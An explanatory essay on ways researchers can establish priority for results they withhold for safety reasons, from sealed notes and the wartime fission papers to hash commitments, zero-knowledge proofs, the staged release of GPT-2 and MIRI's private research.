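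Robert Hooke announced his law of springs as the anagram "ceiiinosssttuv", which unscrambles to *ut tensio, sic vis*, meaning that the force is proportional to the extension (Hachette Learning, *Robert Hooke*). According to Futility Closet (2024), Galileo also used an anagram to announce the phases of Venus, and Newton used one for a central statement of the calculus. In 1669 Christiaan Huygens deposited 14 discoveries with the Royal Society as anagrams, in *Anagrammata propositionum XIV*.

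The weakness of anagrams is that the same letters can spell more than one sentence. Galileo sent anagrams to Johannes Kepler and others around Europe, as the physicist Chad Orzel recounts. Kepler rearranged one about Saturn into a message about moons of Mars. A dishonest author whose idea had failed could search for a better sentence with the same letters.

A sealed note avoids this problem because it contains the whole text. Anyone may leave one with the French Academy of Sciences, which received more than 18,000 between 1735 and 2012, according to Pour la Science (2013). Under the Academy's *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004), a note establishes the date of a discovery without publishing it, but confers no patent rights. The depositor can have the note opened at any time. Otherwise, the Academy opens it after at least 100 years. The Academy still receives about 50 notes a year, according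 to The Connexion's *France's sealed scientific secrets are unlocked 100 years after submission*.

Most depositors probably wanted to protect their priority, but some deposited work to keep it secret. In 1885 Étienne-Jules Marey, a pioneer of high-speed photography, deposited a method for training soldiers to hit moving targets so that only the French army would benefit.

The Academy doesn't check a note's contents when it accepts it, so a deposit doesn't show that the result is correct. In 1903 and 1904 the physicist René Blondlot published 14 papers on a supposed new radiation that he called N rays, and he deposited sealed notes before publishing four of them. Other researchers deposited notes on N rays too, but the rays don't exist.

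### The fission papers

In 1939 a group of physicists tried to combine secrecy with priority on a much larger scale. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that Germany would use published research on uranium fission to build a bomb. On February 2 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group, suggesting that physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what followed.

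In his letter, Szilard promised a telegram if his colleagues agreed on a plan. None came for weeks, and in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons, which might set off further fissions in a chain reaction. Szilard and Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University had found the same thing and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay publishing the group's papers.

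On March 31 Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf sent the French a detailed proposal. Physicists would still submit papers to journals. The journals would certify who was first but delay printing the papers. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and a rival American group promised to cooperate.

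Joliot refused, partly out of concern for priority. His group doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement and feared being overshadowed by those who published. They also thought that losing the lead could cost them funding for nuclear power. An American news service had just reported, wrongly, that their discovery merely confirmed earlier work in Washington, and a certificate from a journal offered little reassurance if newspapers were already crediting others.

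The French overestimated the competition, as Hill and Stein's biologists did. Only Columbia was doing a similar experiment, though Fermi had written to Joliot that he thought every nuclear physics laboratory was studying fission. Joliot also refused because he believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away, and expected any secret shared among four countries to leak. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's 1945 account of the bomb project, attributes the refusal to a letter that one American group had sent to *Physical Review* before it joined the agreement.

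After Joliot's refusal, the Columbia group published too. In April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

A second attempt to withhold fission papers succeeded in 1940. Szilard had by then suggested paying young physicists extra for not publishing, because he thought it unfair to ask them to give up papers for nothing before they had made their names. The government committee he approached did little. In June Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, which decided whether to print them. Within weeks his committee controlled all American publication on the subject. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of their writers' public spirit.

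By then France had fallen, and physicists who had opposed secrecy a few months earlier accepted it. The committee also held back papers by an author's American rivals, so the author could wait without letting them publish first.

*Physical Review* kept its agreement in March 1946, when its editor, John Tate, sent 18 withheld letters and articles for printing, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). One of them, *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, 1946), reported evidence of the element later named plutonium. A note gave January 28, 1941, as the date of receipt and said the letter had been "voluntarily withheld from publication until the end of the war". Glenn Seaborg and Edwin McMillan shared a Nobel Prize in 1951.

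So these authors kept their priority despite a five-year delay. But the bomb project had used plutonium in the meantime, and many leading physicists already knew who had discovered it. If a student keeps a chatbot attack to herself, other researchers don't know that she discovered it.

### How to commit to a secret text

A cryptographic commitment serves the same purpose as a sealed note but doesn't need an academy to store it. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code. Changing one letter of the file changes the code completely. With a good function, nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the file or find two files with the same code.

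Suppose the student with the chatbot attack wants to wait six months before publishing. She takes these steps:

1. She writes down the method and results, adds her name, and attaches a long random string.
2. She runs the whole file through a hash function.
3. She publishes the resulting code somewhere that records the date independently.
4. After six months she publishes the text and the random string, and anyone can hash them and check that the code matches.

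In symbols, she publishes c = H(r, m), where H is the hash function, r is the random string and m is the text. The random string stops readers from testing guesses. Without it, if m were the name of one of a hundred chatbots, a reader could use a computer to hash all hundred names in an instant and see which matched. If r has 256 random bits, the reader would have to try about 10⁷⁷ strings for each name.

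Security researchers at Anthropic use commitments for software flaws found by the company's AI models. In April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) could describe few of these flaws in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* because more than 99% of them were still unrepaired. They instead published hashes of some of the reports and promised to reveal each of those reports within 135 days of telling the affected developer about the flaw.

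Anthropic now keeps a public ledger, which it says held 7,349 hashes on November 2 (Anthropic, 2026). When the waiting period for a flaw ends, the company publishes the hidden document. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) has instructions for checking the document against its hash.

A commitment proves that a text existed by the date its hash became public, but the proof depends on who recorded that date. Anthropic takes the commitment dates in its ledger from its own records and warns that they can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. An outsider who wants firm evidence therefore needs a copy of the ledger that someone else saved at the time.

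The hash doesn't show that the text is correct or that its author did the work, since a dishonest student could publish a hash of a colleague's draft. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their hidden files "could be empty". A hash also doesn't show that a finding matters. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that Anthropic's claim of thousands of severe flaws rested on 198 manual reviews. By November outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94% of them as real. That is good evidence that most of the flaws exist, but it came from people reading the reports, not from the hashes.

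Someone could also cheat by committing to many guesses. To appear to have predicted ten experiments with two possible outcomes each, a researcher could write all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of predictions, publish a hash of each, and later reveal only the correct one. Anthropic's ledger guards against this by never removing a hash, even for a withdrawn or duplicate finding, so readers can see how many commitments the company made. A cheat could still spread her guesses over many accounts, or hash a list of 1,024 hashes and later open only the right entry. Readers should therefore ask to see the whole committed file. A complete machine learning paper is harder to guess than a yes-or-no answer, because its author would have to invent measurements that others later confirm.

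### Proving that a secret method works

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a claim is true without revealing why. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her colour-blind friend. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and Anna tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

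Computers can do something similar with a program. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. Someone who runs the program can prove that it ran correctly and produced 5 without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

Google used this technique in March 2026 for a result about future quantum computers. Its researchers had designed circuits, meaning sequences of quantum operations, for breaking the cryptography that protects Bitcoin and many other systems. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, estimate that the attack needs about a twentieth as many physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, as people had thought. Google wanted to warn the owners of these systems without giving attackers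 the circuits.

The circuit was the secret input to Google's proof. A public program tested the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked the answers, and counted the qubits and operations. The proof showed that a circuit within the stated limits had passed, so readers could check those limits without seeing the circuit.

Trail of Bits, a security company, soon found flaws in Google's program. It built a circuit that used nearly six million operations of the most demanding kind, then forged a proof that the circuit used none, which Google's own checker accepted. Google has since fixed the program, and the flaws did not affect its scientific claim, but readers of such a proof have to trust the software as well as the mathematics.

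The secret lasted about two months, until André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, read the Google team's earlier papers and published circuits built on the same main ideas. His circuits need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 11% fewer of the resource-intensive operations, based on figures in Ivezic (2026), *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*.

In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026), who had designed Google's circuits, writes that he did not expect the secret to survive the year. He argues that announcing a hidden solution draws people to the problem, shows them it is solvable, and reveals to criminals whom to threaten for the details. He concludes, "We should just publish openly."

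The episode shows that a research group can get credit for a result it keeps hidden. Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher on being the first to match Google's circuits, which implies that Google had the result first. But other researchers can study and improve only the published circuits.

Few machine learning results suit a zero-knowledge proof. The student would need a program that runs the chatbot on her secret message and checks the reply. She couldn't run it for most popular chatbots, because only the company has the model's weights. Even with the weights, producing the proof for a large model would take a great deal of computation. She could more easily show the attack to a trusted outsider, who could vouch for it.

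### Why delayed credit works in computer security

Computer security has a working system for crediting researchers who delay publication. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company or project responsible for the software. The company or project fixes the flaw and publishes an advisory, which normally names the researcher. She can then publish the details and list the discovery on her CV.

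This custom, called coordinated disclosure, is a compromise between people who wanted to keep flaws secret and people who wanted to publish them immediately. Babbush and Neven note that it has become an international standard and that leading security groups set strict deadlines. Anthropic normally allows 90 days, with up to 45 more before it releases the details. Trail of Bits describes waiting 30 days after a fix before full publication as current best practice, so that users have time to install it.

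The vendor's records show when the report arrived, and its engineers can confirm that the flaw is real, whereas a commitment provides only a date. Without a deadline, a vendor could postpone both the repair and the finder's credit indefinitely.

Researchers have disclosed some attacks on AI systems this way. In 2023 a team that included Nicholas Carlini found a way to make ChatGPT repeat its training data, told OpenAI, and waited 90 days before publishing.

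For many dangerous machine learning results, no vendor can fix the problem. If the student's method also removes the safeguards from models that people have already downloaded, nobody can recall the copies. A cheap method for imitating voices isn't a fault in any one product, so the researcher has nobody to report it to and no obvious date when publication becomes safe. Machine learning has no accepted deadline for such cases. Google's quantum result raised a similar difficulty, because thousands of organisations would have to replace their cryptography.

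Even vendors often fail to keep up. As of November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of repairs for 629, or about 12%. This share will probably rise because some of the reports were only days old, but AI can now find flaws much faster than volunteers can repair them.

### Showing the answer but not the method

A researcher can also prove her ability by publishing an answer while hiding how she found it. In 1535 the Italian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia won a public contest by solving 30 problems with a secret method for cubic equations. He later told Gerolamo Cardano the method in confidence. Cardano published it in 1545 and credited Tartaglia, but mathematicians still call it Cardano's formula.

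AI companies do something similar when they publish mathematical proofs found by models they haven't released. If the proof is in a language such as Lean, a computer can check every step, so readers don't have to trust the company or know anything about the model. Mathematicians can use the theorem immediately.

A company can publish a correct proof from its model without revealing how it trained the model, how many attempts failed or how much people helped. The same is true of software flaws. Anyone can now check the 27-year-old flaw that Anthropic's model found in the operating system OpenBSD, but outsiders have to trust the company's statement that the thousand runs behind it cost less than $20,000. Public credit goes mostly to the company and the people named in the announcement.

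This approach suits commercial secrecy better than safety-motivated withholding. A theorem is usually harmless, and the company wants to protect the model that found it. In the student's case the answer itself is dangerous, because a criminal could copy the message that proves her attack works.

### Credit depends on use

If the student commits to her paper in October and a rival posts the same result in January, she can prove that she was first. But the NeurIPS rules use the date the rival's paper appeared online, not the date of her commitment. Conferences could change this by treating any rival paper that appeared after an author's commitment as contemporaneous. They would need to require the committed file to contain a complete paper, or researchers would start claiming priority for half-formed ideas.

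Such a rule could prevent much of the loss that the scooped teams Hill and Stein studied suffered from publishing in worse journals. A conference could also review the paper in confidence and print it later with its original date, as *Physical Review* did.

These reforms would help a researcher who delays a paper more than one who never publishes it. Hiring committees want work they can read, and other researchers cite work they can build on. If a researcher publishes only a hash, others cannot test the hidden method on a new model or adapt it to another problem. Trail of Bits observes that the most influential papers are usually those that others can easily repeat.

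The mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin left a sealed note with the French Academy in February 1940, while serving as a soldier, and died a few months later. The note contained an important advance in the mathematics of random motion. After the Academy opened it in 2000, mathematicians honoured him as a pioneer, but they had already spent half a century building on similar ideas that Kiyosi Itô had published.

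## Have these pressures defeated attempts to withhold AI research?

The fear of being scooped, the need for papers and the need to recruit have made withholding harder, but they did not end the two best-documented attempts at it. OpenAI held back its full GPT-2 language model for nearly nine months in 2019, then released it on its own schedule. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began keeping most of its results private in 2018 and was still doing so when it gave up on its main project two years later. Both organisations paid their researchers throughout. A student who thinks about withholding a paper and then posts it leaves no record of having considered it, so the known cases probably make restraint look easier than it is.

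### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI published a paper about the model in February 2019 but released only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the largest to produce disinformation or spam cheaply. In May, according to MIT Technology Review, the company replaced its plan to withhold the full model with a plan to release larger and larger versions over time.

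| Month in 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had released | What outsiders did around then |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity |
| May | 355 million | A student in Munich built his own version of the full model, then decided not to release it |
| August | 774 million | Two recent graduates released their own version of the full model |
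| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Others had already released larger models |

In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) set out a plan to release the full model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed the company's mind. Neither did, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, found minimal evidence of misuse. When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, so withholding the full model would have prevented little. OpenAI may have missed some misuse, though. Hagendorff (2019) points out in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* that the company mainly watched online communities, where people with serious plans might not discuss them.

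By August OpenAI had spoken with five organisations that had replicated GPT-2, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model*. Connor Leahy, the student in Munich, had planned to release his version but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, released theirs. They argued that many people could do the same, and that researchers needed large models to detect the text such models generate.

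A secret that several groups share lasts only as long as all of them keep it. If each of five groups independently has an 80% chance of keeping the secret, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse, because whoever is least worried about the danger decides for everyone. This problem would exist even if nobody gained credit by publishing.

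OpenAI had little to fear from being scooped, because it had already published the paper and anyone who copied the model confirmed the company's result. The copies did not force it to hurry either. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* explains that the company kept to its schedule after larger models had appeared because it wanted to give other developers a test case of a complete staged release.

Withholding may even have improved OpenAI's reputation. Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics who work on language mostly reacted badly and saw no reason to withhold GPT-2 except to attract media attention. A well-known lab can get headlines by announcing that it has something too dangerous to release, but few people would believe an unknown student who did the same.

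A smaller case from the same year also suggests that researchers lose little by withholding only part of a result. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players. Hagendorff notes that they released an outline of the algorithm but not the full code, to avoid harming poker players and online poker companies. They still published a paper on Pluribus in *Science*.

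Some staged releases fail for reasons unrelated to credit. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before it released the weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### MIRI's private research

MIRI studies how to make very advanced AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Its *2018 Update* (2018) announced that staff would keep most results inside the organisation unless they explicitly decided to release them. This went much further than OpenAI's policy on GPT-2, because outsiders would not see even a description of most of the work.

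MIRI withheld research partly for safety. It feared that a better understanding of how to control AI might also help people build more powerful AI, much as probability theory later helped researchers build programs that recognise images, though nobody developed it for that purpose. It expected that finding out where some ideas led would take years. MIRI also wanted to work faster. Its researchers reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, where they didn't have to judge an idea's dangers before mentioning it to a colleague. They also wanted to spend less time explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders.

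MIRI predicted that its policy of withholding research would make it harder to attract and assess researchers, get useful criticism and raise money. It described these drawbacks as substantial, and they had kept it from adopting such a policy years earlier.

Recruitment did take a lot of effort. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) records a target of ten new research staff by the end of 2019. By May of that year MIRI had added three and thought six to eight most likely. It had spent about $170,000 on nine interns, partly because it needed to offer better pay to engineers with other options. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris warned readers that he couldn't answer many questions about his technical work because it was private. He also conducted most of the technical interviews for engineers, so some candidates must have decided whether to join without knowing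 much about the work.

The slow hiring doesn't show how much secrecy hurt recruitment, because MIRI had set an ambitious target before it announced the policy and wanted people with an unusual combination of skills and interests. MIRI avoided part of the career problem by looking for strong programmers without requiring a doctorate or research experience, since such people often have no academic career to protect. Staff could also publish some work. In 2020, for example, Evan Hubinger published a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI.

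MIRI did not face the expected shortage of money. It raised about $5.1 million in 2018. By December 2020 it had received about $6.4 million for the year and saw no need for a formal fundraiser. Over two-thirds of the 2020 money came from a single funder, Open Philanthropy.

MIRI's director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He wasn't sure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory, and he didn't blame secrecy. But MIRI had predicted that it would lose outside criticism by working in secret. An outsider might have spotted a flaw sooner had the work been public, though nobody outside MIRI can check this without seeing the work.

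MIRI's experience is evidence that an organisation can keep research private for years if it has loyal funders and hires people who don't need papers. It is weaker evidence that a university group could do the same, since its members will usually need to apply for jobs elsewhere.

### Anthropic's Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found the flaws that Anthropic published only as hashes.

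Anthropic's researchers had much less reason to resist withholding than the student with the chatbot attack would, since they were well paid and had signed a public account of what the model could do. Restricted access leaves a company in control of a valuable product, but the safety reason was still good, because an attacker could have used the details of unrepaired flaws immediately.

The main threat to Anthropic's withholding is that someone else will find the same flaws. A rival's similar model could find them at any time, whatever Anthropic's researchers think about credit. Publication by outsiders did defeat Google's attempt to keep its quantum circuits secret, though Google had already received credit for them.

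### What researchers said in 2019

The main survey of researchers' views on withholding is now seven years old. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire. The respondents answered in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2.

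Of those surveyed, 59% agreed that research institutions should review work that might do harm before it is published, although only 20% agreed strongly. The survey defined review as serious and informed discussion of the ethics of publishing, so someone could support it and still expect nearly every paper to be published.

About 84% of the respondents thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, while only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. Most would presumably have accepted OpenAI's decision to publish the GPT-2 paper and withhold the model, and fewer would have accepted MIRI's policy or the student's wish to keep her method private permanently. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academics and people in industry.

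Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, and their published work was less influential on average. Those who already cared about AI safety were also more likely to support review. Above all, a researcher gives up nothing by supporting a rule for everyone but might lose a job by withholding her own paper, and the survey had no question about what respondents would do if faced with that risk.

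*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger survey of 2,778 researchers, conducted in 2023. About 70% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, close to the 68% in the 2019 survey. But the questions were mainly about when AI would reach various abilities, so the survey doesn't update the figures on publication.

### Would strict rules drive research underground?

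Hagendorff argues that science's reward system can work against security, so anyone who asks researchers to withhold a result should consider how to replace the reputation they lose. He illustrates the conflict with studies on predicting people's personalities from their digital traces. He thinks withholding these studies might have prevented some political manipulation but would have deprived the researchers of a great deal of recognition.

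He rejects the excuse that somebody else will publish anyway, arguing that this may not be certain and that people imitate good behaviour as well as bad. With GPT-2, Leahy followed OpenAI's lead in withholding, but Gokaslan and Cohen did not. One refusal in five was enough to make a version public, so imitation helps most when very few groups can reproduce a result.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) considers whether strict rules would create a "black market" for research. If a journal rejected a paper as too risky, its authors might release it elsewhere, where fewer experts would examine it. The institute thinks this is unlikely, arguing that researchers need respected journals and conferences to advance their careers and would gain little from other outlets.

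Researchers can get more credit without a conference than that reply suggests. Gokaslan and Cohen announced their model in a blog post, and *WIRED* wrote about them within days. A preprint can also bring credit before peer review. Hagendorff quotes a mathematician's typical answer when asked what to do with a dangerous algorithm, "I would publish it on arXiv immediately." Strict conference rules would probably lead researchers to post some risky papers publicly in such places, more than to share them in secret.

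The institute also suggests a way for reviewers to score risk. The organisers would give each possible harm a weight w for how serious it is, and each reviewer would give it a score s from 0 to 5 for how likely it is. A reviewer's total is

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The conference would average the totals and send papers above some threshold to experts, impose stricter conditions on them or reject them. Suppose, with invented numbers, the threshold is 20 and a reviewer of the chatbot attack considers two harms. Fraud has weight 5 and likelihood 4, and loss of privacy has weight 3 and likelihood 2. The total is 26, so the paper needs further review. If the student persuades the reviewer that the likelihood of fraud is only 2, the total falls to 16 and the paper passes. This system gives the student, who knows most about the danger, a reason to play it down.

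The institute also wants publishers to keep a public list of rejected papers and the reasons for rejecting them, to prevent bias. This could backfire, because listing a paper rejected as dangerous would show potential misusers what to look for.

The Partnership on AI, a group of companies, academics and civil society organisations, helped run the workshops behind the Montreal report. In 2021 it published its own advice, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, which asked research leaders to consider harmful consequences earlier in a project and to commend researchers who identify them. It also asked conferences to set up a separate review for risky papers. Praise would make the student less inclined to hide the danger in her paper, but it would do little for her if she withheld the paper and had to apply for jobs without it.

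Conferences can refuse papers on ethical grounds. Zhang and colleagues report that NeurIPS rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions for this reason in 2020. Researchers could still post the rejected papers elsewhere.

### Why companies can buy silence and universities don't

Frontier labs largely overcame the same pressures by paying people. A company that pays for secrecy keeps most of the benefit, but a university earns nothing when secrecy prevents an attack, and nobody pays its researchers to withhold their work.

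The sums would be small by the labs' standards. OpenAI's average stock award in 2025 would cover $100,000 each for 15 students. Donors will sometimes pay for private research, as they did at MIRI, although they paid for its staff's work in general and not to keep particular papers hidden.

Paying researchers for each paper they withhold might encourage them to look for dangerous results. Whoever paid would also need to see the method to judge whether it was real, and each extra reader makes a leak more likely. Fixed salaries avoid most of these problems because the researcher earns the same whatever she finds.

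### Should anyone weaken the pressure to publish?

Researchers should publish most machine learning results, so a reform that makes them more cautious could easily do more harm than good. Suppose that one in every thousand of the roughly 20,000 papers that the three big conferences accepted in 2026 was too dangerous to publish, which is about 20 papers. If a new reward for restraint led authors to withhold all 20, but also 1% of the harmless papers, the public would lose about 200 useful ones.

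Whether this would be worth it depends on how bad the 20 are. It clearly wouldn't be if each would only have embarrassed a company, but it might be if one would have helped somebody make a weapon. The example also leaves out dangerous papers whose results another group would have published soon afterwards, since withholding those gains only a little time.

Withholding can harm defenders too. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 partly so that researchers could learn to detect its output. Rewarding researchers for withholding work would also suit authors with something to hide, such as weak experiments that others might fail to repeat.

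These are good reasons to keep the general rule that researchers get credit for publishing, but weaker reasons to deny credit to the rare researcher who withholds a dangerous result. A reward available only after independent experts had confirmed both the result and the danger would leave nearly everyone else's incentives unchanged.

### Rewarding restraint

The simplest proposal is to give awards. Since 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, has given an award to people who helped prevent disasters. The first went to Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who refused to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo in 1962. Judges could recognise him because the crisis was long over. No major machine learning conference appears to have a prize for withholding a result, and naming a recent winner would also reveal that a dangerous method existed.

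Credit for documented restraint would work more like coordinated disclosure in computer security. A panel could read the student's paper in confidence and give her a certificate describing its quality but not its method. Machine learning researchers have so far given such credit only informally. Leahy became well known for deciding not to release his model, and in 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, which later released large language models openly. But he had publicly described what he had built, which the student may not be able to do safely.

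Governments have tried confidential publication for decades. In 1956 the US National Security Agency started an internal *Technical Journal*, in which its cryptographers and engineers could publish classified papers for colleagues with clearance. This works when an employer's own experts can read the papers and the author expects to stay. A university that promoted someone for secret work would need outside referees who were allowed to read it, and any university that later considered hiring that person would have to trust those referees' judgement or arrange its own review. Universities don't seem to have tried this for dangerous machine learning results.

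Funders have gone further in AI, though at an earlier stage of research. In 2020 Stanford University began an Ethics and Society Review for one of its AI grant programmes. Applicants had to describe how their project might harm society and what they would do about it, and the university held back the money until a panel was satisfied. More than half of the researchers who answered a follow-up survey said the review had influenced their project's design. A student loses much less by changing a project at that point than by withholding a finished paper, because she still has time to produce something she can publish.

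Such a review can't catch a danger that nobody foresaw, and the student may not have expected her attack to work so well. To cover that case, a funder could promise in advance to extend her grant if independent experts agreed that she should delay or withhold the paper. Six more months of salary would give her time to write another paper. No large AI funder appears to offer such an extension.
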